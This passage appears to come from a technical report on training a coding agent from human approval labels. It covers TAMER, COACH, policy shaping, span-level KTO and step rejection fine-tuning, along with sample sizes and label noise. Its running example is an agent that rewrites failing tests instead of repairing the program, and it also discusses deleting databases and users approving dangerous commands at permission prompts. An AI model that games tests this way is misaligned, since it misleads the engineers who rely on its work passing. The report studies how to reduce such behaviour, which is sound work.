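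Language-model agents rarely meet this condition. The model's input includes everything that has happened in the run, so two runs that differ in one early word never reach exactly the same situation again. Jia and colleagues note that their coverage measure then essentially turns back into coverage of whole runs. Their guarantee would help the company only if its model treated similar situations as the same. A pretrained model does this to some extent, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

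In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to an agent that gathers new runs as it learns. With good coverage, learning from run labels takes only about T times as many runs as learning from step labels. But they also construct a two-step problem, with a reward described by d numbers, where the number of runs required with run labels grows exponentially with d. With step labels, about d²/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of the best policy. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the agent may stay in a region where its runs reveal nothing new. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future values together.

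In experiments, step labels have often done better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems, with a larger model supplying the labels in place of people. Labels on each step produced significantly better judges than labels on whole solutions at every amount of data tested, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues, who compare what the best method can achieve with each kind of label and ignore powers of T. They suggest that such gaps probably come from current training methods.

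A model can also learn something about steps from run labels alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether whole solutions were right, then tested whether they could find the wrong steps. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging whole solutions, but later in training it became worse at judging steps. The company could try such a judge on its own runs if engineers check some of the steps it flags.

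### TAMER

Another way to handle credit assignment is to ask the reviewer about each action. In TAMER, the 2000s method mentioned at the start, the agent learns to predict how a human trainer would reward each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up predicted rewards over later steps, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered the consequences. A denial at step 37 counts against that action, even if the damage would appear only at step 50.

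*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) tested the method on Tetris. By its third game, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, learning about ten times as fast as the best agents without a trainer. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also by Knox and Stone, presents human feedback as a way to reduce the number of trials in areas where each one is expensive, such as driving.

Credit assignment is still partly a problem when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. Trainers press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and by then a robot may have taken dozens more actions. TAMER therefore divides each reward among the recent actions. A permission prompt avoids this problem because the agent waits for the answer.

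### COACH and feedback that depends on the agent

A trainer's opinion of an action changes as the agent improves, although TAMER assumes it stays the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this in an experiment where online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. After every step, the workers moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route.

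Workers gave the first step of that route an average score of +9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 when it had already been taking the same route, and −10.8 when it had been taking the best one. They were apparently judging whether the dog was improving.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Here Q is the expected result if the agent takes action a in situation h and then acts as usual, and V is the expected result if it acts as usual from h onward. Suppose that, when a test fails, rewriting the test is worth 0, asking an engineer for help 0.5 and repairing the program 1. If the agent almost always rewrites tests, V is close to 0 and asking for help has an advantage of about +0.5. Once the agent almost always repairs the program, V is close to 1 and the advantage of asking for help is about −0.5. A reviewer could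 reasonably approve the first request for help and deny the second.

A company that pools action labels from several versions of its agent should record which version each label refers to, because an old approval may have meant only that the agent was doing better than before.

The COACH algorithm uses this kind of feedback directly. If the trainer gives feedback f, the weights change by

α f ∇ log π(a | h)

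where α is the learning rate. This is the policy-gradient update with f in place of r − b. As the agent improves, the advantage of its usual action shrinks towards zero, so trainers can stop rewarding what it already does well without making it forget. TAMER can go wrong here. In one demonstration, the trainer gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. TAMER took the single reward as evidence that staying was worth less than it had predicted, and the robot drove off.

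COACH can also spread feedback over earlier steps through an eligibility trace, a running sum in which each action's share is multiplied by λ, a number below 1, at every later step. If λ were 0.9 and a developer interrupted a coding agent at step 37, that step would get full weight, step 36 would get 0.9, step 30 about 0.48 and step 1 about 0.02. This assumes that the fault is usually recent, which is plausible for an interruption but less so for a verdict on a finished run.

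MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Using a game controller, one of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the two that combined others. Ordinary rewards used λ = 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in about half a second. A special large reward used λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70% of its share. The trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, so these training times may not apply to ordinary users.

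*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to a Minecraft world where the agent sees only raw pixels. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) showed that COACH can settle on suboptimal behaviour under three kinds of human feedback, including feedback based on advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues proved in the same paper that a modified version converges for all three.

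### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, read each label as evidence about whether an action is the best one, without turning it into a reward. Suppose a reviewer labels the best action correctly with probability C, called the consistency. If an action has Δ more approvals than denials in a given situation, then

Pr(action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and a lead of three approvals, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. The formula starts from even odds, and each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here. Each denial divides them by the same number, so ten approvals and seven denials count the same as three approvals alone.

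| Lead in approvals | C = 0.6 | C = 0.8 | C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 77% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each label from a reviewer with a consistency of 0.8 adds an average of 0.6 to a good action's lead, so a lead of three takes about five labels. With a consistency of 0.6, the same confidence requires a lead of 11, which takes about 55 labels.

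These figures hold only if the reviewer's errors are independent. Three approvals from an engineer who skims every diff in the same way are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The labels must also be for the same action in the same situation. That is easy in a small game, but a coding agent almost never sees the same text twice, so the company would have to decide which situations count as the same. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each label refers to the action just taken, and leave credit assignment to later work.

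Tests of policy shaping used simulated reviewers in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where the agent also learned from the game's own rewards. With a perfect label after every action, policy shaping beat three methods that turned labels into numerical values. With labels on half the actions and a consistency of 0.8, it was the best method in Frogger but not in Pac-Man.

The agent needs an estimate of C, the consistency of the labels. When C was 0.8 but the agent assumed 0.55, it learned little more than it would have without labels. Assuming perfect consistency (C = 1) sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can produce a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. At C = 1, a single mistaken approval would make the agent certain that a wrong action was right.

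### Reading verdicts from users' replies

Few people will label every action of a coding agent, but users often react several times during a session. *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026 by the developers of the Qwen models, describes how they trained an agent on such reactions. They collected 125,528 runs in which senior engineers at their company used a coding assistant for everyday work. The runs contained 535,737 rounds, or about four per run, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's complete response.

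A language model, Qwen-Plus, classified each user's reply as feedback on the previous round. The developers first removed the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs to keep the model's input focused on the conversation. The model had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also labeled separately whether the user's reaction was reasonable. If the assistant had followed its instructions but the user rejected the work, the model marked the reaction as both negative and unreasonable.

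Of the rounds after the opening request, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users who got what they wanted usually moved on to the next request. If each run had one opening request, the data contained about 82,000 negative rounds and 14,000 positive ones. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative rounds and 18.7% of the neutral ones. Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of the negative rounds, and misunderstandings for 21.1%.

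The developers compared three ways to train on this data. The first was to imitate everything and ignore the verdicts, which solved an average of 41.8% of tasks on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The second was also imitation, but with different weights for approved and denied parts:

| Weight on denied parts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (plain imitation) | 41.8% |
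| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (denied parts dropped) | 37.2% |

Dropping the denied parts therefore made the agent worse. Discarding whole runs that had failed or that users had abandoned brought no significant gain either. This is probably because a denied response still contains many useful steps, such as finding the right file or running the right test. The results don't follow a smooth pattern. A weight of 0.5 did worse than 0, so part of the gain at 0.8 may be luck.

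### KTO on parts of a run

The third method, span-level KTO, applies KTO to stretches of a run instead of the whole run. A span is a continuous stretch of the assistant's output with the same verdict, usually its response to one request. For each span k, the developers calculate

rₖ = Σ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

over the tokens in that span only, where y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before token t. The loss is then

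- for an approved span, −λ_w σ(β(rₖ − z))
- for a denied span, −λ_l σ(−β(rₖ − z))
- for neutral text, the ordinary imitation loss, −log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

The reference point z is a moving average of rₖ over recent spans. The imitation loss lets training use the neutral text, which makes up most of the data.

Shorter spans also reduce the flattening of KTO's curve on long runs. If the 10,000-token run in the earlier example were split into four equal spans, each would have r = 7.5 and keep about 87% of its initial training pressure, compared with 18% for the whole run.

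Span-level KTO had the best results on all five benchmarks that the developers used. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation and about 55% for weighted imitation. It beat plain imitation by 7.8 points on the multilingual version of SWE-bench. Scores also improved on SWE-bench Pro, and rose from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software around it, plain imitation scored 62.3%, weighted imitation 67.0% and span-level KTO 67.4%, so weighted imitation achieved nearly all of the gain over plain imitation.

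The agent also behaved better on tasks it failed to solve. An AI judge scored its runs on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 on six kinds of fault. On unsolved tasks, the score for efficiency rose by 34.5%, for communication by 26.5% and for avoiding execution errors by 13.9%. On solved tasks, none of the six scores rose by more than 6.8%. Benchmarks that count only solved tasks don't measure this improvement, but a user whose task failed would probably notice it.

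These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, who trained chatbots on reactions in public chat logs and sometimes made them worse. The Qwen developers had professional users who made specific complaints, and their judge could mark unclear replies as neutral. However, the developers compared the best saved version from each method, which tends to inflate the scores. Span-level KTO also differs from imitation in both its loss and its use of the verdicts, so the verdicts alone may not explain the gain.

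### Keeping the good steps of a failed run

A span can still contain dozens of steps. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* works at the level of single steps. The researchers examined 20 failed runs of a coding agent and found that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction, while the rest were useful exploration or harmless. Filtered fine-tuning discards failed runs whole, which removes about 61% of the runs in the dataset JetBrains used.

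In one method, a language model reads each failed run once and labels every step as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery. Training then skips the loss on the mistakes but leaves them in the text that the agent reads. The agent doesn't learn to repeat a mistake, but it can learn from later steps how to recover from one.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on runs from a stronger model and tested each version seven times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

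| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 successful runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs without the mistakes | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs without the mistakes | 32.2% |

Skipping the mistakes added 2.0 points when the model trained only on failed runs. Training on both these cleaned runs and the successful ones added 1.3 points over standard filtering, or between six and seven tasks.

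Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since even training on failed runs, mistakes included, raised the score from 7.0% to 27.7%. The company can't expect this benefit, because its runs come from its own agent, which can already take the good steps in them. Step labels would be more useful to the company for training the agent against its mistakes.

Leaving out denied material improved results for JetBrains but worsened them for the Qwen developers, probably because the Qwen developers dropped whole responses, including the good steps, while JetBrains dropped only the steps that its judge considered harmful. Filtering individual steps can still go wrong, because a strict judge removes useful steps and a lenient one leaves mistakes in. JetBrains recommends adjusting the strictness for each dataset.

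### When step labels are worth the cost

Labelling every step is slow. If an engineer needed five more seconds for each of 50 steps, a seven-minute review would take over four minutes longer, and the company's 500 reviews would need about 35 extra hours. Most of those labels would only confirm that routine steps, such as opening a file, were correct.

Marking only the step that caused a denial takes much less time, because the engineer has usually found it already. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking passages made comparisons take 9% longer. A similar increase would add about 38 seconds to a seven-minute review, or roughly two hours for all 200 denied runs. Choosing one of 50 equally likely steps also provides up to 5.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit from the verdict. By the simplified noise calculation above, one marked step could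 be worth about as much as 50 run labels.

Step labels help most when runs are long, labels are scarce and a single action usually decides the verdict. They would add little to Cursor's autocompletion, where each suggestion is a single step and millions of verdicts arrive every day. They also work poorly when no single action is at fault. If an agent wastes time opening 30 files it doesn't need, a reviewer might still approve each step individually. In other runs the cause is hard to find. A poor design choice at step 5 may do no visible harm until step 40, and an engineer who marks step 40 would train the agent against the wrong action.

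A model could suggest the step for engineers to confirm or correct, which would save time when the fault is obvious. Engineers should still find the step themselves in a random sample of runs, because a plausible suggestion is easy to accept without checking.

The company could ask the engineers to mark the earliest action they would have refused, if any, in each of its 200 denied runs. It could then apply span-level KTO, treating each marked action as a denied span and the rest of that run as neutral. In 80 of the denied runs, the agent had repaired the program and the engineers objected to something else. With run labels alone, those denials count against the repair, but the marks would make them count against the action the engineers refused.

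## How many labels are enough

Whether the company's 500 labels are enough depends on what it wants to do with them. About 60 reviews of each version of the agent can confirm that a common fault has become much rarer, but it takes thousands to show that a serious failure almost never happens. The number needed for training depends on how narrow the change is and whether the agent can already do what the reviewers want.

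### Detecting an improvement

Suppose the company retrains its agent and wants to know whether engineers now approve more of its runs. Approval rates vary by chance from sample to sample, so a small sample can suggest an improvement that isn't there or hide a real one. If the old version's true approval rate is p₁ and the new version's is p₂, the company needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

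labels for each version. The constant is (1.96 + 0.842)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two versions are equally good (the significance level), and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size (the power).

| Change in approval rate | Labels for each version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 80 |
| 60% to 70% | 350 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 |
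| 60% to 62% | 9,300 |
| 97% to 98% | 3,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. This matters when the company compares training methods. If filtered fine-tuning gave a 70% approval rate and KTO gave 73%, the company would need about 3,550 reviews of each to detect the difference reliably.

The company could save work by using its 500 existing verdicts as the sample for the old version. About 260 reviews of the new version would then be enough to detect a rise to 70%. But the engineers would know which version they were reviewing, and the new tasks might be easier. The engineers also can't test the new version on the original 500 tasks, because it has trained on them.

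A better way to save reviews is to run both versions on the same new tasks, so that differences in task difficulty don't add noise to the comparison. Suppose the new version is approved and the old one denied on 15% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 5%. Detecting this ten-point gain would take about 150 tasks, or 300 reviews, compared with 700 reviews if each version had its own tasks.

The company should also choose the number of reviews in advance. If it ran the test after each 20% of the reviews and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%.

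Measuring the fault directly takes fewer labels than measuring approval. If training reduced the share of runs with a rewritten test from 30% to 10%, about 60 runs from each version would be enough to detect the drop. The same change would raise the approval rate only from 60% to about 71%, because engineers deny some repairs and overlook some rewrites. Detecting that rise would take about 270 labels for each version.

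### Ruling out a rare failure

Some failures, such as deleting a production database, are so serious that the company wants to know they almost never happen. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3. After n runs without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

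If none of its 500 runs deleted a database, the company can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. Even 0.1% may be too high, since at that rate an agent that completes 1,000 runs a day would delete a database about once a day. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the company would need about 4,700 runs, with no second failure, to bring it down to 0.1%.

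These figures assume that the reviewed runs resemble the agent's runs in actual use, and that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, as with the rewritten tests, the number of runs required rises from 3,000 to 3,750. The count also starts again whenever the company retrains the agent, because training on one behaviour can change others.

A program can do much of this work. For example, it could search all 3,000 runs for commands that delete data, so the engineers would read only the runs it flags. This works only for failures that somebody has thought to search for.

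### Training an approval predictor

An approval predictor has to learn which features of a run matter to the reviewers, such as whether the agent edited a test or how many files it changed. According to standard learning theory, a predictor that weighs d features needs roughly d/ε labels to get its error rate within ε of the best possible weighting, provided that weighting fits every verdict. If no weighting fits them all, it needs roughly d/ε² labels. With ten features and a target of 5 percentage points, these formulas give 200 and 4,000 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms.

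A language model represents each run with thousands of numbers instead of ten. With 4,096 numbers, the second formula gives 1.6 million labels. Predictors built on pretrained models usually need far fewer, because pretraining has already organised the text so that a few combinations of these numbers capture most of what matters. The company can't determine the effective number of features by inspecting the model, so it has to measure a learning curve. It could train predictors on 100, 200 and 400 labels and test each on the remaining 100. Testing on 100 labels measures accuracy only to within about 8 percentage points, but repeating the process with a different 100 held out each time narrows this to about 3.5.

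*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) measured how the number of earlier decisions available from a user affects a model's accuracy in predicting whether that user will allow or deny an agent access to their data. With no earlier decisions, the model predicted 66.9% of the user's answers correctly. Accuracy rose to 77.7% with decisions on one to four earlier queries, and to 85.1% with four to 16. Over the same range, the share of denials that the model wrongly predicted as approvals fell from 30.6% to 15.2%.

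Accuracy rose this quickly partly because the model had other information. Along with the user's earlier decisions, its input included predictions based on similar users, which were 83.3% accurate on their own. Its weights did not change. Accuracy also varied with how consistent the user was. The model was right 98.0% of the time for one user who allowed about the same share of requests in every area of life, but only 49.0% for another who shared travel and health data freely and often refused to share financial data.

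*FlyRoute* (2026) reports a longer learning curve for a related problem, choosing which specialised agent should answer a developer's question. Accuracy on new questions rose from 78.0% at the start to 84.1% after 500 queries and 89.8% after 7,211. The first 500 queries added about 6 points, about as much as the next 6,711. On questions about server hardware, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 64.6% over the first 500 queries before eventually reaching 81.3%. The number of human verdicts may differ from the number of queries.

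A few hundred real verdicts can contain very few examples of any one fault. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe an assistant that serves over 30,000 employees at the chip company NVIDIA. In three months it received 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were thumbs-down. The researchers wanted to fix cases where the assistant sent a question to the wrong one of its seven specialised components. A language model flagged 140 suspected cases, but only 32 had actually been misrouted.

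The researchers combined these 32 corrections with the 729 queries that had received a thumbs-up and removed duplicates, leaving 685 queries. They used about 410 of these to train a small model to choose the component. It scored 96% on the rest, up from 14% before training and equal to the much larger model it replaced. Corrections made up only about 5% of the data, so a small model that copied every choice of the larger one, mistakes included, would also have scored about 95%. The result suggests that about 410 examples were enough to copy an existing skill, but it doesn't show whether 32 corrections were enough to fix the fault.

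Another fault was that the assistant sometimes misinterpreted a question when rephrasing it. The researchers read 250 of the thumbs-down cases, found ten examples of this fault, and had a larger model write 5,000 examples similar to four of them. Accuracy was 73.8% before training and 77.5% after. If the test set contained 500 synthetic examples, as their 10% split implies, this difference could easily be chance unless the two models mostly failed on the same examples.

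### Changing behaviour with a few hundred labels

The most useful experiment for the company would be to train copies of one agent on 50, 500 and 5,000 human labels and compare the results. Such experiments are hard to find for language-model agents, so most of the evidence comes from simpler systems.

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons made by a program in place of a person. With 1,400, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Human answers usually ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. In *TraCeS* (2025), a person watched only 100 runs of a simulated running robot and labelled each by whether the robot fell within 150 steps. A robot trained on these labels stayed within the limits more often than robots trained with two other methods.

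The closest match to the company's 500 labels comes from *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained an image generator on one prompt at a time, such as "photo of one blue rose in a vase". In each of eight rounds, a person marked 64 new images as good or bad and picked the best one, for a total of 512 labels. Across four prompts, success rates rose from 35–42% to 75–99.5%.

Progress was slower where the original model rarely succeeded. Only 12% of its images for the prompt "1 hand" showed a normal hand, and training on 1,152 labels raised this to 34%. An earlier method had needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33%.

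Not all of this efficiency would carry over to a coding agent. The researchers used the best image in each round to give every other image a graded score. When they instead used the plain good-or-bad labels as rewards on one prompt, success rose from 40% to 78%, compared with 91% for the full method. They also generated new images from random noise similar to the noise that produced the approved ones, and a coding agent has no obvious equivalent. Most importantly, all 512 labels were for the same prompt, while the company's 500 cover different tasks. But training the model to avoid nudity on one prompt also raised the share of safe images on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%.

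### Reinforcement learning from one example

In some research, one label appears to be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 rose from 36.0% to about 74%, close to the result of training on 1,209 problems.

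The single example consisted of a problem and its reference answer, so a program could check any number of attempts against it. At each training step, the model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem and the program marked each one right or wrong. Accuracy peaked after 1,860 steps, by which time the program had marked about 1.9 million answers. A person who took five seconds to mark each answer would need about 2,650 hours.

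A human label applies to only one run. If an engineer approved a single run of a task, policy gradient could use that label for one small update, but GRPO couldn't use it.

Much of the improvement also did not depend on correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues replaced the reference answer with 929725, which the model almost never produced, so it earned almost no reward. Accuracy still reached 64.4%, compared with 74.8% with the correct answer. A term in the training formula that encouraged varied answers raised accuracy to 63.4% on its own. Part of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The method also worked less well on another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which improved only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

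Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, extended the method to other subjects. Training on one basic algebra problem raised a model's average score across mathematics, science and other subjects from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on a selected set of 1,389 problems raised it to 25.0%. Training on the single problem used about 287,000 automatic verdicts, from 140 steps with 128 copies of the problem and 16 answers to each copy. Including the same problem in the prompt as an example, with no training and therefore no verdicts, raised the average to 19.4%, which is more than half of the gain from training on it.

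The company can generate verdicts in this way wherever it can write a rule. For example, a program can deny every run in which the agent changed a test file, however many runs there are. But the program can't easily tell when the change was justified because the test was wrong, so people would still have to judge those cases.

### Labels, tasks and runs in published cases

Published counts are hard to compare because an "example" can mean a human verdict, a task or a run. One human judgement can also count more than once, as when Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into two labels.

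| Case | Verdicts from people | Verdicts from machines | Distinct tasks | Runs or outputs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 comparisons | A predictor's scores | 1 | Over 100 times what people saw |
| Image generator (Hiranaka and colleagues) | 512, plus the best image in each round | A similarity score for each image | 1 | 512 |
| Clothes-folding robot (Amin and colleagues) | 600 | Estimates of progress | 1 | 600 |
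| Robot arm (Luo and colleagues) | About 1,200 images | A classifier's verdicts on camera images | 1 | Usually 1 to 2.5 hours of practice |
| NVIDIA's assistant (Shukla and colleagues) | 1,224 ratings, with 32 corrections | 140 suspected errors | 685 queries | About 410 queries |
| Windows agent (Lu and colleagues) | None in training | One for each action, possibly over 30,000 | Over 4,000 | 4,820 |
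| Coding agent (*The Verification Horizon*) | None given directly | 535,737 rounds, based on users' replies | Engineers' everyday work | 125,528 |
| Meta's chatbot (Han and colleagues) | About 100,000 hearts | A predictor's scores | Users' conversations | Roughly 5 million replies |
| Cursor's autocompletion | Up to 25–33 million for each update | None | Users' everyday work | One suggestion for each verdict |
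| Mathematics model (Wang and colleagues) | None | About 1.9 million | 1 | About 1.9 million |
| Mathematics model (Li and colleagues) | None | About 287,000 | 1 | About 287,000 |

The robots and the image generator learned from 500 to 1,200 human labels, but each had only one task. Systems that handled many kinds of work relied on machine judges or very large numbers of users. The company is instead trying to use a few hundred human labels spread over hundreds of tasks. The most similar case is NVIDIA's assistant, but its trained model only had to choose among seven options.

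### An estimate for the company

About 200 to 1,000 run labels are probably enough to change one common habit of an agent. The company's 500 labels should therefore be enough to make the agent rewrite tests noticeably less often. This is an estimate, because no published case exactly matches the company's situation.

The earlier noise calculation for 50-step runs gives a similar range. By that calculation, the company needs 49 to 196 runs that contain a rewrite. Since the agent rewrote the test in 30% of its runs, the company would need about 160 to 650 labels in total. With 200-step runs, it would need about 660 to 2,650. If engineers mark the action they object to, it may need far fewer, perhaps around 100.

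The estimate depends on three conditions:

- The approval rate is between roughly 20% and 80%, and the fault is common. If the agent rewrote tests in only 1% of runs, the same calculation would give about 4,900 to 19,600 labels.
- The change is narrow, and the agent can already do what the reviewers want. The company's agent repairs the program in 70% of runs, so training only has to make an existing behaviour more common. The image generator's slow progress with hands shows what can happen when good behaviour is rare.
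- The labels are reliable. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had completed their tasks, and pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of verdicts. Agreement could be lower for code, where reviewers may have different standards.

The estimate doesn't apply to a general goal such as writing better code. Engineers denied 80 of the company's runs for reasons unrelated to rewritten tests. If those denials had 20 different causes, each would have only four examples on average. Training might stop the agent from rewriting tests but leave most of these other faults unchanged.

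The company could check the estimate on its own agent by training copies on 125, 250 and 500 labels and having each copy attempt several hundred new tasks. A program could find the runs in which the agent changed a test, so engineers would need to review only those. If the rate of unjustified test changes was still falling between 250 and 500 labels, collecting more would probably help.

### How many hours the reviews take

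The time a label takes depends mostly on how much the reviewer has to read. The table compares a five-second decision, such as an answer to a permission prompt, with a seven-minute review of a finished run and a one-hour review of a long one.

| Purpose | Labels | At 5 seconds | At 7 minutes | At 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a fault has fallen from 30% of runs to 10% | 120 | 10 minutes | 14 hours | 120 hours |
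| Change one common habit (estimate) | 200–1,000 | 17–83 minutes | 23–117 hours | 200–1,000 hours |
| Detect a rise in approval from 60% to 70% | 700 | 1 hour | 82 hours | 700 hours |
| Show that a failure rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 hours | 350 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Detect a rise in approval from 60% to 62% | 18,600 | 26 hours | 2,170 hours | 18,600 hours |

At an hour per run, detecting a two-point improvement would take one person about nine years of full-time work. A company with long runs can realistically use training to reduce a common fault and confirm that it has become rarer, but it would need automatic checks for rare failures and small improvements.

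Having several people judge each run multiplies the reviewing time. In the phone-agent benchmark, two to four students judged each of the 931 runs, for a total of between 1,862 and 3,724 reviews. At seven minutes each, the reviews would take 217 to 434 hours, not counting the discussions that settled disagreements.

Agents can learn from ordinary use instead of separate reviews. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that trains personal agents on users' corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback. This takes no extra reviewing time, but the company would have less control over which runs get feedback.

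Reviewers can also judge only part of each run. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. They estimated that comparing whole runs would take about ten times as long per judgement. In the company's case, a program could extract each change to a test file, with the task and the failing test's output, and an engineer could judge whether the change was justified. At 30 seconds each, 500 verdicts would take about four hours, compared with 58 hours for 500 full reviews.

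## Mistaken, careless and missing labels

The estimate of 200 to 1,000 labels assumed that reviewers are reliable. The company can make up for random mistakes by collecting more labels, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, extra labels only teach the agent that pattern more firmly.

### What random mistakes cost

Suppose reviewers flip a share η of their labels at random, in both directions. If a type of run deserves approval with probability p, reviewers approve it at a rate of

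p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

The first η is the same for every type of run, so it cancels when the company compares two types, and the observed difference is 1 − 2η times the true one. The number of labels needed to detect a difference is proportional to one over the square of that difference, so random flips multiply the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Share of labels flipped | Share of the true difference that remains | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
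|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

With 20% of labels flipped, a true rise in approval from 60% to 70% looks like a rise from 56% to 62%. Detecting it takes about 1,050 labels for each version of the agent instead of 350. The smaller gap alone multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.8, and approval rates closer to 50% also vary more by chance.

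Disagreement between reviewers gives a rough estimate of η. Two reviewers who err independently agree with probability (1 − η)² + η². The students who judged phone agents agreed on 88.4% of verdicts, which implies an η of about 6% and a need for about 1.3 times as many labels. This method misses shared mistakes, because reviewers who overlook the same fault still agree.

Reviewers may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If they approve a fraction *a* of the runs they should deny and deny a fraction *b* of the runs they should approve, the observed difference is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the training signal in GRPO contains the same factor. They also prove that, with a penalty on drift, the agent's final success rate is lower than with perfect rewards, however long training continues. According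 to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning stops when 1 − *a* − *b* is zero and reverses when it is negative, which happens when reviewers approve bad runs more often than good ones.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring carelessness requires showing people commands that they should refuse.

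Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

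The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who answered 50 prompts may have differed from those who met the dangerous command early. The announcement doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

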